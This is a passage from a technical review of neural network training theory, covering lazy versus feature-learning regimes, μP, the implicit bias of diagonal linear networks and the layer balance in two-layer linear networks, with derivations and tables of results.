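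The initial size of W depends only on a + b, but a also affects the speed of learning. The multiplier n^(−a) enters once in the gradient of w and again when the change in w becomes a change in W, so the effective learning rate for W is proportional to n^(−2a−c). Adding a number θ to every a, subtracting θ from every b and subtracting 2θ from c therefore leaves the trained function unchanged.

Not every parameterisation gives a usable limit. Yang and Hu call one *stable* if its hidden activations start at order one and, as n increases, both the activations and the outputs stay bounded at the start and after any fixed number of training steps. Instability also matters in practice, since large models often use 16-bit numbers, which have a limited range. A stable parameterisation is *nontrivial* if the output changes at all during training in the limit. Training becomes unstable if the learning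 rate is too high and trivial if it is too low.

How much the features move depends on one more exponent, r, defined so that the last hidden layer's activations change by about n^(−r). In a two-layer network, the change in the features is the learning rate, times the square of the first layer's multiplier, times the size of the last-layer weights through which the error signal passes. This gives

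r = c + 2a₁ + min(a₂ + b₂, 2a₂ + c)

where the subscripts number the layers. The two options in the minimum are the exponents of the last layer's initial weights and of the changes that training makes to them, and the larger of these weights sets the size of the signal. For the NTK parameterisation the formula gives r = 0 + 0 + ½ = ½, and for the mean-field one r = −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. In a deeper network, an update to a matrix between two hidden layers acts on n activations at once, which subtracts 1 from the exponent for that layer. The layer whose update has the largest effect then determines r.

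The table lists the common choices, with values for the first, middle and last layers in that order. The standard column is the usual default in software such as PyTorch, but with the learning rate lowered to keep training stable. Its value of r assumes at least two hidden layers.

| | Standard, learning rate lowered | NTK | Mean-field (two layers) | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, –, 1 | −½, 0, ½ |
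| b | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, –, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
| c | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Initial size of entries of W | 1, n^(−½), n^(−½) | 1, n^(−½), n^(−½) | 1, –, n^(−1) | 1, n^(−½), n^(−1) |
| Effective learning rate for W | n^(−1), n^(−1), n^(−1) | 1, n^(−1), n^(−1) | n, –, n^(−1) | n, 1, n^(−1) |
| Initial output | 1 | 1 | n^(−½) | n^(−½) |
| r | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Limit | kernel | kernel | feature learning | feature learning |

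The main theorem, which Yang and Hu call the Dynamical Dichotomy, shows that every stable and nontrivial choice falls into exactly one of two regimes. If r = 0, the features change by an order-one amount. If r > 0, the network follows kernel gradient descent with a kernel that stays fixed during training.

The definitions alone don't make the kernel regime and feature learning mutually exclusive, because the kernel regime concerns how the outputs evolve and feature learning concerns the hidden layer. The reason they exclude each other is easiest to see with tanh. In a kernel limit, doubling the learning rate must exactly double the change in the output after one step. If the inputs to the tanh neurons move by an order-one amount, the neurons start to saturate and the output change no longer doubles. In the NTK scaling, those inputs move so little that tanh is effectively linear. Without a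 nonlinearity, the argument can break down. A two-layer linear network that trains only its first layer learns features and follows a fixed kernel at the same time, so the theorem assumes tanh or a smooth approximation to the ReLU.

The theorem also excludes some limits one might expect. For example, no choice of exponents gives an infinitely wide network that follows a second-order Taylor expansion around its initial weights. When r = 0, the kernel of the hidden activations changes along with the features, so the features cannot merely rotate in a way that leaves their inner products unchanged for all inputs.

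Many researchers had believed that great width itself prevents a network from learning features, a belief Microsoft Research attributes to the dominance of tangent-kernel theory. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, say that theorists had equated infinite width with kernels and Gaussian processes "carelessly in hindsight". Most stable scalings are in fact lazy, since any r above zero produces lazy training, while feature learning requires r to be exactly zero.

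### Why the default becomes lazy, and how μP avoids it

The standard parameterisation becomes lazy at large widths as a side effect of keeping training stable. Training is unstable at these widths unless the learning rate falls, and the lower rate freezes the features.

A three-layer linear network shows how. Let h be the n activations of the first hidden layer, W the n × n matrix that follows, and V the last-layer weights, so that f = V · (Wh). The entries of h are of order one and those of V are of order n^(−½). Suppose that only W trains, with learning rate η, and write χ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. One gradient step changes the second hidden layer and the output by

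Δ(Wh) = −ηχ (h · h) V

Δf = −ηχ (h · h)(V · V)

Since h · h is about n and V · V is about 1, the output changes by about ηn. To keep that change finite as n grows, η has to be of order 1/n. But then the second hidden layer changes by about V, and each of its entries by only about n^(−½), which is 1% at a width of 10,000. Raising the learning rate to n^(−½) would change the features by an order-one amount, but it would also change the output by about √n, which is 100 at the same width.

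The instability arises because the update aligns the hidden activations with the last-layer weights V. At the start the two are independent, so the n products of their entries mostly cancel and the sum is of order one. The change in the activations points along V, so its products with V all have the same sign and add up. Microsoft Research describes this correlation between updates and activations as the key to finding a limit that learns features.

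Dividing the output by a further √n solves the problem. The entries of V then have order 1/n and V · V is about 1/n, so a constant learning rate changes both the second hidden layer and the output by an order-one amount. The first layer still barely moves, because the gradient reaching each of its neurons is of order 1/n. Raising that layer's effective learning rate by a factor of n corrects this. With both changes, the network is in the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable choice, up to the shift by θ described above, in which every layer's update has an order-one effect and the last layer's initial weights also pass an order-one change on to the output. With a single hidden layer, μP is the mean-field parameterisation.

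They checked the learning-rate prediction by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. As the networks widened, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/width under the standard parameterisation and stayed constant under μP.

Standard networks of ordinary size can still learn features, because the features freeze only in the limit of infinite width. Their movement during training shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the width, so a network has to be 100 times as wide for the movement to fall by a factor of ten. Experiments on images locate the boundary between the lazy and rich regimes at finite width.

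### Word2Vec and Omniglot

In a kernel limit, pretraining does not help with transfer learning, which means training a network on one task and reusing its features on another. The pretrained features have the same inner products as random ones, so a new last layer trained on them does no better than one trained on the features of an untrained network. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining does not help even when the whole network is then trained on the second task. They also tested the two kinds of limit on tasks that depend on learned features.

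Word2Vec learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. The network is linear with one hidden layer. It receives the average of the words around a gap and learns to tell the missing word from randomly chosen ones. The hidden activations for a single word then serve as that word's vector. The test is to complete analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The model takes the vector for "man", subtracts the one for "woman", adds the one for "queen", and picks the word whose vector has the largest inner product with the result. The training text came from two Wikipedia datasets, text8 with 71,291 distinct words and the larger fil9 with 142,276.

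Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In each test task, the model is given one example of each of five characters and has to classify new examples of them, so random guessing scores 20%. Yang and Hu first trained each model on many such tasks with MAML, a method for finding initial weights that adapt well after a few gradient steps. At test time, they trained the model for 20 gradient steps on the five examples. The feature-learning networks were again linear with one hidden layer.

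| Model | Word2Vec, text8 | Word2Vec, fil9 | Omniglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit, linear network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.68% |
| Kernel limit, ReLU network | – | – | 47.82% |
| Narrower finite network | 41.58% (width 256) | 54.24% (width 256) | 64.54% (width 8) |
| Wider finite network | 42.56% (width 1,024) | 55.69% (width 1,024) | 66.41% (width 8,192) |
| Feature-learning limit | 43.31% | 56.45% | 66.42% |

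The zeros for Word2Vec follow from the theory. With random vectors, the kernel model's answer is in effect a random draw from the whole vocabulary, so on text8 it is right about once in 71,000 questions. Omniglot is a more informative comparison because the kernel models can learn something there. They keep their last layer between tasks and so benefit from earlier training, but they remain almost 19 percentage points behind. A linear network with learned features also beats a nonlinear one with fixed features by that margin.

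The finite networks approach the feature-learning limit as they widen. On Omniglot, the network of width 128 already scores 66.31%, and widening it further changes the score by less than the variation between runs. On these tasks, the feature-learning limit models real networks well, while the kernel limit models them poorly.

Yang and Hu's experiments cover fewer cases than their theorem. They chose tasks where feature learning was known to matter, and fixed kernels do much better on some image datasets. They used linear networks because the exact feature-learning limit of a deep nonlinear network is impractical to compute. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of training steps, so they could check nonlinear networks against the theory for only a few steps. *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* (Yang, Santacroce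 and Hu, 2022) avoids this problem by defining a different feature-learning limit for such networks, the π-limit.

### Training time, input size and optimisers

The dichotomy holds when the number of training steps stays fixed while the width n goes to infinity. If the number of steps grows with the width, a network in the NTK scaling can leave the kernel regime, and with a large learning rate, a number of steps proportional to log n may be enough. Yang and Hu defend assuming a fixed number of steps by citing evidence that, for a given amount of compute, it is better to train a larger model for a shorter time.

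The theorem also keeps the number of inputs fixed as the width grows, so the width eventually far exceeds it. In real networks, it often doesn't. In the text8 experiment, the network had 71,291 inputs, one per word, and at most 1,024 hidden neurons. Its infinite-width limit is equivalent to a linear network with 142,582 neurons. The width-256 network still came within two percentage points of the limit, which is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

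The classification also does not account for constants that are independent of width, so two networks with r = 0 can differ greatly in how far their features move. For example, dividing a mean-field network's output by a small constant γ has the same effect as a large α, and a small enough γ makes the network arbitrarily lazy even at infinite width. The exponents divide networks sharply into two regimes, but richness can still vary continuously among networks with the same exponents.

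Yang and Hu's proof covers stochastic gradient descent, but most large models train with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for every weight. On its first step, Adam uses essentially only the sign of each gradient, so even weights with tiny gradients move. Yang and Littwin proved that the same dichotomy holds for Adam and any other optimiser that processes gradients entry by entry, so using Adam does not by itself take a network out of the kernel regime. In the kernel limit, the evolution of the outputs still does not depend on changing features, but their rate of change is no longer linear in the errors. μP also has a version for these optimisers.

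### What the features of wide networks do during training

*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) tracks how training in the rich regime changes the singular values of a wide network's weight matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. At initialisation, they form a continuous band whose shape random matrix theory predicts. Training adds a structured update to the weights, and once this update is strong enough, a few singular values separate from the band. These outliers correspond to directions that the network has learned.

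The calculation is difficult because the learned directions depend on the random starting weights, whereas the classical theory of such outliers assumes that the two are independent. Lauditi and colleagues derived equations that account for this dependence. The equations correctly predicted the outliers in a four-layer tanh network that learned a quadratic function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with μP, the band stayed where it was, which shows that even rich training can leave most of a weight matrix looking random. A few outliers emerged and followed similar paths at widths from 256 to 2,048.

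The outliers also help explain why learning rates behave differently in the two scalings. The largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel limits the learning rate, as the kernel did in the one-weight model. Lauditi and colleagues studied deep linear networks whose width, input dimension and number of samples all grow together, without assuming that the width far exceeds everything else. Under μP, the largest eigenvalue grew during training in nearly the same way at every width, so the largest stable learning rate hardly changed with width. Under the NTK parameterisation, its growth depended strongly on the width and approached that of a lazy network as the width increased. The stability under μP lets engineers tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

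The picture of a fixed band with a few outliers fails for tasks with many outputs. In a width-256 network trained on ImageNet, an image dataset with many classes, training shifted the band and stretched it into a tail. The effect was stronger in language models trained on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). These models choose among about 50,000 possible next tokens, far more than their width, which was 768 in one example. Lauditi and colleagues reproduced this kind of change in a linear network whose number of outputs grows with its width, but they could solve that model for only one step of gradient descent.

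## Diagonal linear networks: initialisation scale and the choice of solution

In a diagonal linear network, a single formula describes which solution training reaches at every initialisation scale, from fully lazy to fully rich. Woodworth and colleagues derived it for a model that computes an ordinary linear function of d inputs, f(x) = β · x, but builds each coefficient from two squared weights:

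βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ²

This is equivalent to a two-layer linear network in which each hidden neuron receives only one input and has incoming and outgoing weights of equal size. The subtracted square allows negative coefficients and lets every weight start at the same value s while β starts at zero. With only w₊, β could start at zero only if the weights did, and gradient flow would never leave that point.

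The network can express exactly the same functions as linear regression, so any difference in the result comes from training. The model is 2-homogeneous, so s² acts like the output multiplier α.

### From gradient flow to a regulariser

Let xⱼᵢ be input i of training example j, and let gᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ xⱼᵢ, where rⱼ is the residual on that example. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the weights follow

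dw₊ᵢ/dt = −2gᵢ w₊ᵢ

dw₋ᵢ/dt = 2gᵢ w₋ᵢ

Each weight changes in proportion to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If Gᵢ is the integral of gᵢ over the training so far, then w₊ᵢ = s exp(−2Gᵢ) and w₋ᵢ = s exp(2Gᵢ). Squaring and subtracting gives

βᵢ = s² (exp(−4Gᵢ) − exp(4Gᵢ)) = 2s² sinh(−4Gᵢ)

The hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2, is close to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large.

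At the end of training, −4Gᵢ equals Σⱼ νⱼ xⱼᵢ, where νⱼ is −4 times the integral of the residual on example j. Inverting the hyperbolic sine then gives

arcsinh(βᵢ / 2s²) = Σⱼ νⱼ xⱼᵢ

The right-hand side is a linear combination of the training inputs. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, a smooth convex function Q(β) is smallest, among all β that fit the data, at the point where its gradient is such a combination. So gradient flow minimises whichever Q has arcsinh(βᵢ / 2s²) as its derivative in βᵢ. Integrating gives

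Q_s(β) = s² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/s²)

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Q_s is strictly convex, so only one solution minimises it, and there is no need to compute the νⱼ. Woodworth and colleagues assumed that gradient flow ends at a perfect fit. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) reports a later proof that it does whenever a perfect fit exists.

In a linear model, gradient flow finds the weights closest to the initialisation that fit the data. Woodworth and colleagues calculated the regulariser that this rule would give for a diagonal linear network. It agrees with Q_s when s is very large or very small but differs in between, so gradient flow on the diagonal network does not generally find the closest weights.

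### The two limits

When s is large, βᵢ/s² is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so

Q_s(β) ≈ (1/4s²) Σᵢ βᵢ²

Training then reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as ordinary linear regression does from zero.

When s is small, βᵢ/s² is large for every coefficient that isn't close to zero, and q(z) is close to |z|(ln|z| − 1). This gives

Q_s(β) ≈ Σᵢ |βᵢ| (ln(1/s²) + ln|βᵢ| − 1)

As s goes to zero, ln(1/s²) outgrows the other two terms in the bracket. Dividing by it leaves Σᵢ |βᵢ|, the sum of absolute values, which tends to favour sparse solutions, those with many zero coefficients.

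No kernel method has this preference, whatever its kernel. A kernel norm comes from an inner product, so it must satisfy the parallelogram law:

‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖²

For a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the absolute-sum norm gives 4 + 4 = 8 on the left and 2 + 2 = 4 on the right.

The tangent kernel changes in a correspondingly simple way. Under gradient flow the product w₊ᵢw₋ᵢ stays at s², because one weight shrinks by the factor by which the other grows. It follows that

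K(x, x') = 4 Σᵢ √(βᵢ² + 4s⁴) xᵢxᵢ'

If s² is much larger than every coefficient, the square root stays near 2s², so the kernel is nearly constant. If s² is small, the kernel weight on input i is about 4|βᵢ|, so coefficients that are already large change faster.

### One equation at several scales

The single training example from before requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The formula gives β₁ = 2s² sinh(ν) and β₂ = 2s² sinh(2ν), and substituting these into the equation determines ν. The last two columns show the factor by which each input's kernel weight grows during training.

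| s² | β₁ | β₂ | Sum of absolute values | Kernel growth, input 1 | Kernel growth, input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 | 4.9 | 48 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 50 | about 5,000 |

The solution moves from (0.4, 0.8), which has the smallest Euclidean norm, towards (0, 1), which has the smallest sum of absolute values. At s² = 1 it is still almost the lazy solution, (0.4, 0.8).

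The early growth rates explain why β₁ disappears. The second input is twice as large as the first, so g₂ is twice g₁ and β₂ grows at twice the exponential rate. β₂ must grow by a factor of about 1/s² to get near 1. In the same time, β₁ grows only by the square root of that factor, 1/s, from about s² to about s. Learning then stops because β₂ fits the data almost alone.

### Sparse regression

The choice of solution matters greatly when the true coefficients are sparse. Woodworth and colleagues drew d-dimensional inputs from a standard normal distribution and generated targets from a linear function with r nonzero coefficients, each equal to 1/√r, plus noise of variance 0.01. In the rich limit, about r log d examples are enough to generalise well, whereas the lazy solution requires on the order of d.

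The lazy solution does badly because it can only be a linear combination of the P training inputs. Without noise, it is the projection of the true coefficient vector onto the space those inputs span. For random inputs, this projection keeps on average only P/d of the vector's squared length. With P = 100 and d = 1,000, the lazy network fits every training example but misses on average 90% of the signal. If the true vector has r = 5 nonzero coefficients, r log d is only about 35, well below P.

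Woodworth and colleagues also measured, for each number of examples, the largest s that brought the test error down to 0.025. This s was extremely small near the minimum number of examples that the absolute-sum solution needs, but much larger with slightly more data. Extra examples can therefore partly compensate for an initialisation that isn't fully rich.

### How small the initial weights must be

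The lazy limit is much easier to reach than the rich one. Suppose the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution has norm 1. Woodworth and colleagues' bound then guarantees that s of about 20 gives a solution whose squared norm is within 1% of the minimum, whatever the dimension. The required s grows only polynomially as the tolerance shrinks.

Their guarantee for the rich limit requires an exponentially small s because the relative contribution of the ln|βᵢ| term in Q_s falls only like 1/ln(1/s²). They also proved that some purposes require such small values. For example, s must be below about 10⁻³⁸ for Q_s to be proportional to the absolute sum within 1% for all coefficient vectors in 1,000 dimensions.

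That condition covers every possible vector, and a particular dataset can allow a much larger s. In the example above, the error is about s, so s only has to be about as small as the error we want, rather than exponentially small. Matt and Stöger found that, for fixed data, the distance from the absolute-sum solution (when there is only one) shrinks at the exact rate s^(2(1−ϱ)), where ϱ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data.

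A small move from the absolute-sum solution to another solution makes some zero coefficients nonzero and may reduce the absolute values of the others. ϱ is the largest possible ratio of the total reduction in the nonzero coefficients' absolute values to the total increase in those of the zero coefficients. From (0, 1), raising β₁ by 2c lowers β₂ by c, so ϱ = ½ and the rate is s, as the table shows. If ϱ is close to 1, some dense solution has almost as small an absolute sum as the sparse one, and convergence is very slow. With ϱ = 0.99, cutting the error tenfold requires making s 10⁵⁰ times smaller.

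Noise tends to produce this situation. Matt and Stöger fitted 300 coefficients, five of them nonzero, to 60 examples. Without noise, the absolute-sum solution recovered the true coefficients and the error fell quickly as s shrank. With noise, ϱ was close to 1, and that solution had many more nonzero coefficients because it also had to fit the noise.

### What depth changes

With L layers, the model becomes βᵢ = w₊ᵢ^L − w₋ᵢ^L. The same derivation works for L ≥ 3, but a power law replaces the hyperbolic sine:

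βᵢ = s^L h(Σⱼ νⱼ xⱼᵢ)

h(z) = (1 − z)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + z)^(−L/(L−2))

Here the νⱼ are again constants, one per example, with a different scaling. Woodworth and colleagues proved that at every depth the limit is the Euclidean norm for large s and the absolute sum for small s. They found the second result surprising because an explicit penalty on the squared weights of an L-layer diagonal network would favour a small Σᵢ |βᵢ|^(2/L), which gets further from the absolute sum as the network gets deeper.

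Depth speeds up the approach to the rich limit. Matt and Stöger showed that with three or more layers the error shrinks like s^L, and ϱ affects only the constant factor. In the example, a two-layer network with s² = 0.0001 leaves β₁ at 0.010, while a three-layer network with s³ = 0.0001 leaves it at 0.0007. The difference again comes from the growth rates. At depth 3, a small weight grows at a rate proportional to its square, so the faster weight suddenly becomes large when the slower one has only about doubled.

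This advantage is largest in noisy problems. In Matt and Stöger's experiment with 3% noise, networks with three or more layers at practical initialisation scales estimated the true coefficients about as well as the absolute-sum solution did. The two-layer network was still less accurate at s² = 10⁻⁷.

Small initial weights also slow training, because they start the network near a saddle point of the loss at zero, where the gradient vanishes. If gᵢ stays roughly constant, the time a weight takes to grow from s to order one is proportional to ln(1/s) at depth 2 and to 1/s^(L−2) at greater depths L. But a deeper network can start from larger weights. To bring β₁ down to about 0.001 in the example, s has to be 0.001 at depth 2 but can be about 0.05 at depth 3.

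Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggest using the largest s that still generalises well. In their experiments with nonlinear networks, the standard initialisation lay just outside the lazy regime, and networks trained from it generalised well and remained easy to train.

### Initialisation shape

So far, every weight has started at the same value. The relative sizes of the initial weights, which Woodworth and colleagues call the shape of the initialisation, also affect the solution. If both weights for input i start at s·cᵢ, the regulariser becomes

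Q(β) = Σᵢ s²cᵢ² q(βᵢ / s²cᵢ²)

For large s, this is proportional to Σᵢ βᵢ²/cᵢ², so coefficients with larger initial weights are penalised less. For example, doubling the initial weights of the first input moves the lazy solution to (1, 0.5), as setting β₁ = 2u₁ did earlier. As s shrinks, the cᵢ affect only a term that becomes negligible next to ln(1/s²), so the solution still tends to (0, 1). At s² = 0.0001 it is (0.04, 0.98), so the shape still has a visible effect.

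Woodworth and colleagues saw the same pattern in a ReLU network with 10,000 hidden neurons and a single input. They changed the relative scale of its two layers without changing the initial output. With large initial weights, the trained functions resembled smooth cubic curves whose form depended on this relative scale. With small initial weights, the network joined the training points with straight lines regardless of the relative scale.

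The shape of the initialisation stops affecting the rich limit only if it stays fixed as s shrinks. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, point out that if the initial weights go to zero at different rates, the quantity minimised in the limit is a *weighted* absolute sum, in which |βᵢ| is multiplied by ln(1/sᵢ), where sᵢ is the initial weight for coefficient i. If the weights of the first input start at s and those of the second at s³, |β₂| counts three times as much as |β₁|, and the solution of β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 tends to (2, 0) rather than (0, 1). Both solutions are sparse, but they use different inputs. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) also finds a modified absolute-sum norm in the limit of infinitesimal initial weights, for deep diagonal networks and for general two-layer ones.

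If the two layers have separate weights, the relative size of those weights at initialisation also matters. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* that training stays lazy when the two layers' initial weights are sufficiently unequal in size, even if their product is tiny.

### Noise, step size and stopping time

Finite steps and random batches both change the solution by changing the effective initialisation. With learning rate η, one step multiplies w₊ᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and w₋ᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so it multiplies their product by 1 − 4η²gᵢ². Gradient flow would keep this product at s². As long as the steps aren't too large, the product shrinks every time, and training ends roughly where gradient flow from smaller initial weights would end.

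Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved a similar result for a continuous-time model of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses random batches. If the learning rate is small enough, the noisy path converges with high probability to the minimiser of the same regulariser, but with a smaller effective s. When the training loss falls more slowly, the effective s is smaller and the preference for sparse solutions is stronger.

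They tested this on 40 examples with 100 coefficients, five of them nonzero. SGD generalised better than full-batch gradient descent from the same start. When they calculated the effective initialisation of an SGD run and started full-batch gradient descent from there, it reached nearly the same solution as SGD. Adding random noise to the training labels strengthened the effect, although too much noise can prevent convergence. They expect noise to make no difference in the lazy regime, because both methods then behave like regression on the same fixed features.

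Even and colleagues analysed the discrete steps themselves and found that large steps help SGD but can hurt full-batch gradient descent. In an experiment with 20 examples and 30 coefficients, of which three were nonzero, larger steps lowered the test loss of SGD and raised that of gradient descent. Both methods had a smaller effective initialisation, but its shape differed between them.

The shrinkage for input i depends on its squared gradients, which are largest early in training. The full-batch gradient is large mainly for inputs with nonzero true coefficients, so their effective initial weights shrink most. The weighted absolute sum then penalises exactly the coefficients the network should find. The gradient on a single random example is noisy and about equally large for all inputs, so SGD shrinks their effective initial weights evenly. The difference between full-batch gradient descent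 and SGD is greatest just below the learning rate at which training diverges.

In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) extended the discrete analysis to networks of any depth whose layers all start equal. They proved convergence for suitably bounded steps and showed that the effective initialisation changes by an amount at most proportional to the largest step. Earlier results for deep diagonal networks had required exponentially small steps.

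*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) compares the training path from a small initialisation with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of absolute coefficients. Longer training corresponds to a weaker penalty. The match is exact if the lasso solutions change monotonically as the penalty weakens, and approximate otherwise. A diagonal network whose training is stopped early therefore behaves much like a lasso with some penalty left, which may be preferable when the data are noisy.

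### Width and matrix factorisation

In the diagonal model, lazy training requires large weights, and the output stays small only because w₋² is subtracted. Widening a network can make it lazy without large weights. Woodworth and colleagues studied this with matrix factorisation, where the model is a d × d matrix M = UVᵀ and U and V each have n columns. Each measurement in the training data is a weighted sum of the entries of M.

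Let the entries of U and V start as independent random numbers with standard deviation τ. Each entry of M is a sum of n products with random signs, so its typical initial size is τ²√n, which sets the initial output scale σ. The tangent kernel depends instead on UUᵀ and VVᵀ, whose diagonal entries are sums of n squares. The squares don't cancel, so the size of these entries is τ²n = σ√n. This larger quantity plays the role that s² has in the diagonal model.

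For example, with n = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, σ√n is 10, so training is fairly lazy even though the initial output is small. The two scalings of infinitely wide networks fit the same rule, because σ√n grows without limit if the output is divided by √n but stays constant if it is divided by n.

Woodworth and colleagues proved this rule exactly only for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that any two give the same product in either order. Diagonal matrices are the simplest case. In the limit where n goes to infinity and σ to zero while σ√n approaches 2μ², if training reaches zero error, its solution minimises Q_μ applied to the singular values of M. For small μ, this quantity is close to the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. For large μ, it approaches the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries.

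Matrix completion, which means filling in a matrix from some of its entries, uses measurements that don't commute. Minimising the Frobenius norm fills the gaps with zeros, so it needs nearly all of the d² entries. For a matrix of low rank r, minimising the nuclear norm can recover the missing entries from roughly d^1.2 · r known ones, up to logarithmic factors.

Woodworth and colleagues tested matrix completion on 10 × 10 matrices of rank one, with 60 known entries. Training found a solution with almost the smallest possible nuclear norm when σ√n was well below 1, but hardly moved the unknown entries from their random initial values when it was well above 1. The transition occurred at about σ√n = 1 and became somewhat sharper as the width grew. For measurements that don't commute, they proved only that a symmetric version of the model becomes lazy when σ√n goes to infinity. Their evidence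 for the rich regime is experimental, and Azulay and colleagues cite later negative results on whether any such regulariser describes matrix factorisation in general.

The preference for few nonzero coefficients also depends on the diagonal structure. Azulay and colleagues proved that a fully connected two-layer linear network with one output approaches the minimum-Euclidean-norm solution as the scale of its initial weights goes to zero, even though its tangent kernel changes during training. This is consistent with a preference for low nuclear norm, because a matrix with a single row has only one nonzero singular value, so its nuclear norm equals its Euclidean norm. A network can therefore learn features and still reach a solution that training with a fixed kernel would also reach.

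## Two-layer linear networks: the balance between layers

As in diagonal networks, making one layer much larger than the other can keep training lazy even when the output starts near zero. The smallest network that shows this has one weight in each layer:

f(x) = a·w·x

Take a single training example with input 1 and target y, and write β = aw for the output on it. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = w(y − β)

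dw/dt = a(y − β)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. It follows that a² and w² both grow at the rate 2aw(y − β), so their difference

δ = a² − w²

keeps its initial value throughout training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, trace this conservation law to a symmetry: doubling a and halving w leaves the output unchanged.

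The tangent kernel is a² + w². Because (a² + w²)² = (a² − w²)² + 4a²w², both the kernel and the speed of learning depend only on δ and β:

K = a² + w² = √(δ² + 4β²)

dβ/dt = √(δ² + 4β²) (y − β)

The table shows three starting points for y = 1. A value of κ far below 1 predicts lazy training, and in this model κ = (y − β)/K.

| δ | Initial a, w | Initial β | κ at the start | Kernel, start to end | Time until β = ½ |
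|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 to 10.2 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 2.24 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 0.02 to 2 | 2.3 |

With δ = 10, the kernel grows by only 2%, and the error shrinks almost exactly as exp(−10t). With δ = 0, the kernel is 2β and grows a hundredfold. In this case, the output follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly while β is small, then quickly, then slowly again as the error approaches zero.

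In the first row, almost all the learning happens in w, which moves from 0 to 0.315, while a moves only from 3.162 to 3.178. The large value of a makes w learn quickly. Because a also supplies nearly all of the kernel and barely changes, the kernel barely changes either.

Finite steps also shrink the conserved quantity δ here, but only slightly when the learning rate is small. A step with learning rate η multiplies δ by 1 − η²(y − β)², so with η = 0.01 and an error y − β of 1, each step shrinks δ by 0.01%. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) finds the same η² dependence for ReLU neurons trained on random batches. At learning rates near the limit of stability, δ is no longer approximately conserved, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that these rates make the layers more equal.

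### With several inputs, the sign of δ matters

With one input, a and w are interchangeable. With several inputs, w becomes a vector, the network computes β · x with β = aw, and the kernel is

K(x, x') = a² x · x' + (w · x)(w · x')

The first term weights all input directions equally, and the second adds weight along the current direction of w. The conserved quantity is now δ = a² − ‖w‖². *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves this model exactly for whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

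If a is much larger than w, the first term dominates and stays nearly constant, so training is lazy. If the layers are balanced (δ = 0), the kernel changes in both size and direction, so training is rich. If w is much larger than a, the network can quickly change the length of β but not its direction. It first fits the data as well as it can along β's initial direction, with an almost fixed kernel, and only then turns β towards the target. Kunin and colleagues call this delayed rich learning.

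The delay can be long. Suppose the target vector has length 1, w starts at 60° to it, and δ = −10. Within a few tenths of a unit of time, β settles at a length of about 0.5, where the loss is still 75% of its value at zero output. β takes about 25 units to turn to within 8° of the target.

The sign of δ also affects which solution training reaches when there are several. In the earlier example, β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, suppose β starts very close to zero and points along the first input. If δ is zero or positive, Kunin and colleagues' formula gives a solution near (0.4, 0.8), the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. If δ is very negative, β keeps its initial direction and ends near (2, 0).

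Separate learning rates for the two layers have a similar effect. The conserved quantity becomes η_w a² − η_a ‖w‖², where η_w and η_a are the learning rates of w and a, so raising η_w acts like enlarging a.

### Singular directions are learned one after another

A network with several outputs computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of its two layers. If the inputs are whitened, the network only has to learn the matrix of correlations between targets and inputs. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of one input direction and one output direction, each with a strength m.

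Saxe and colleagues solved the case where the initial weights already line up with these pairs. Each pair then trains independently, like a one-weight-per-layer network with target m. If the layers are balanced, the learned strength u of a pair follows

du/dt = 2u(m − u)

u(t) = m e^(2mt) / (e^(2mt) − 1 + m/u₀)

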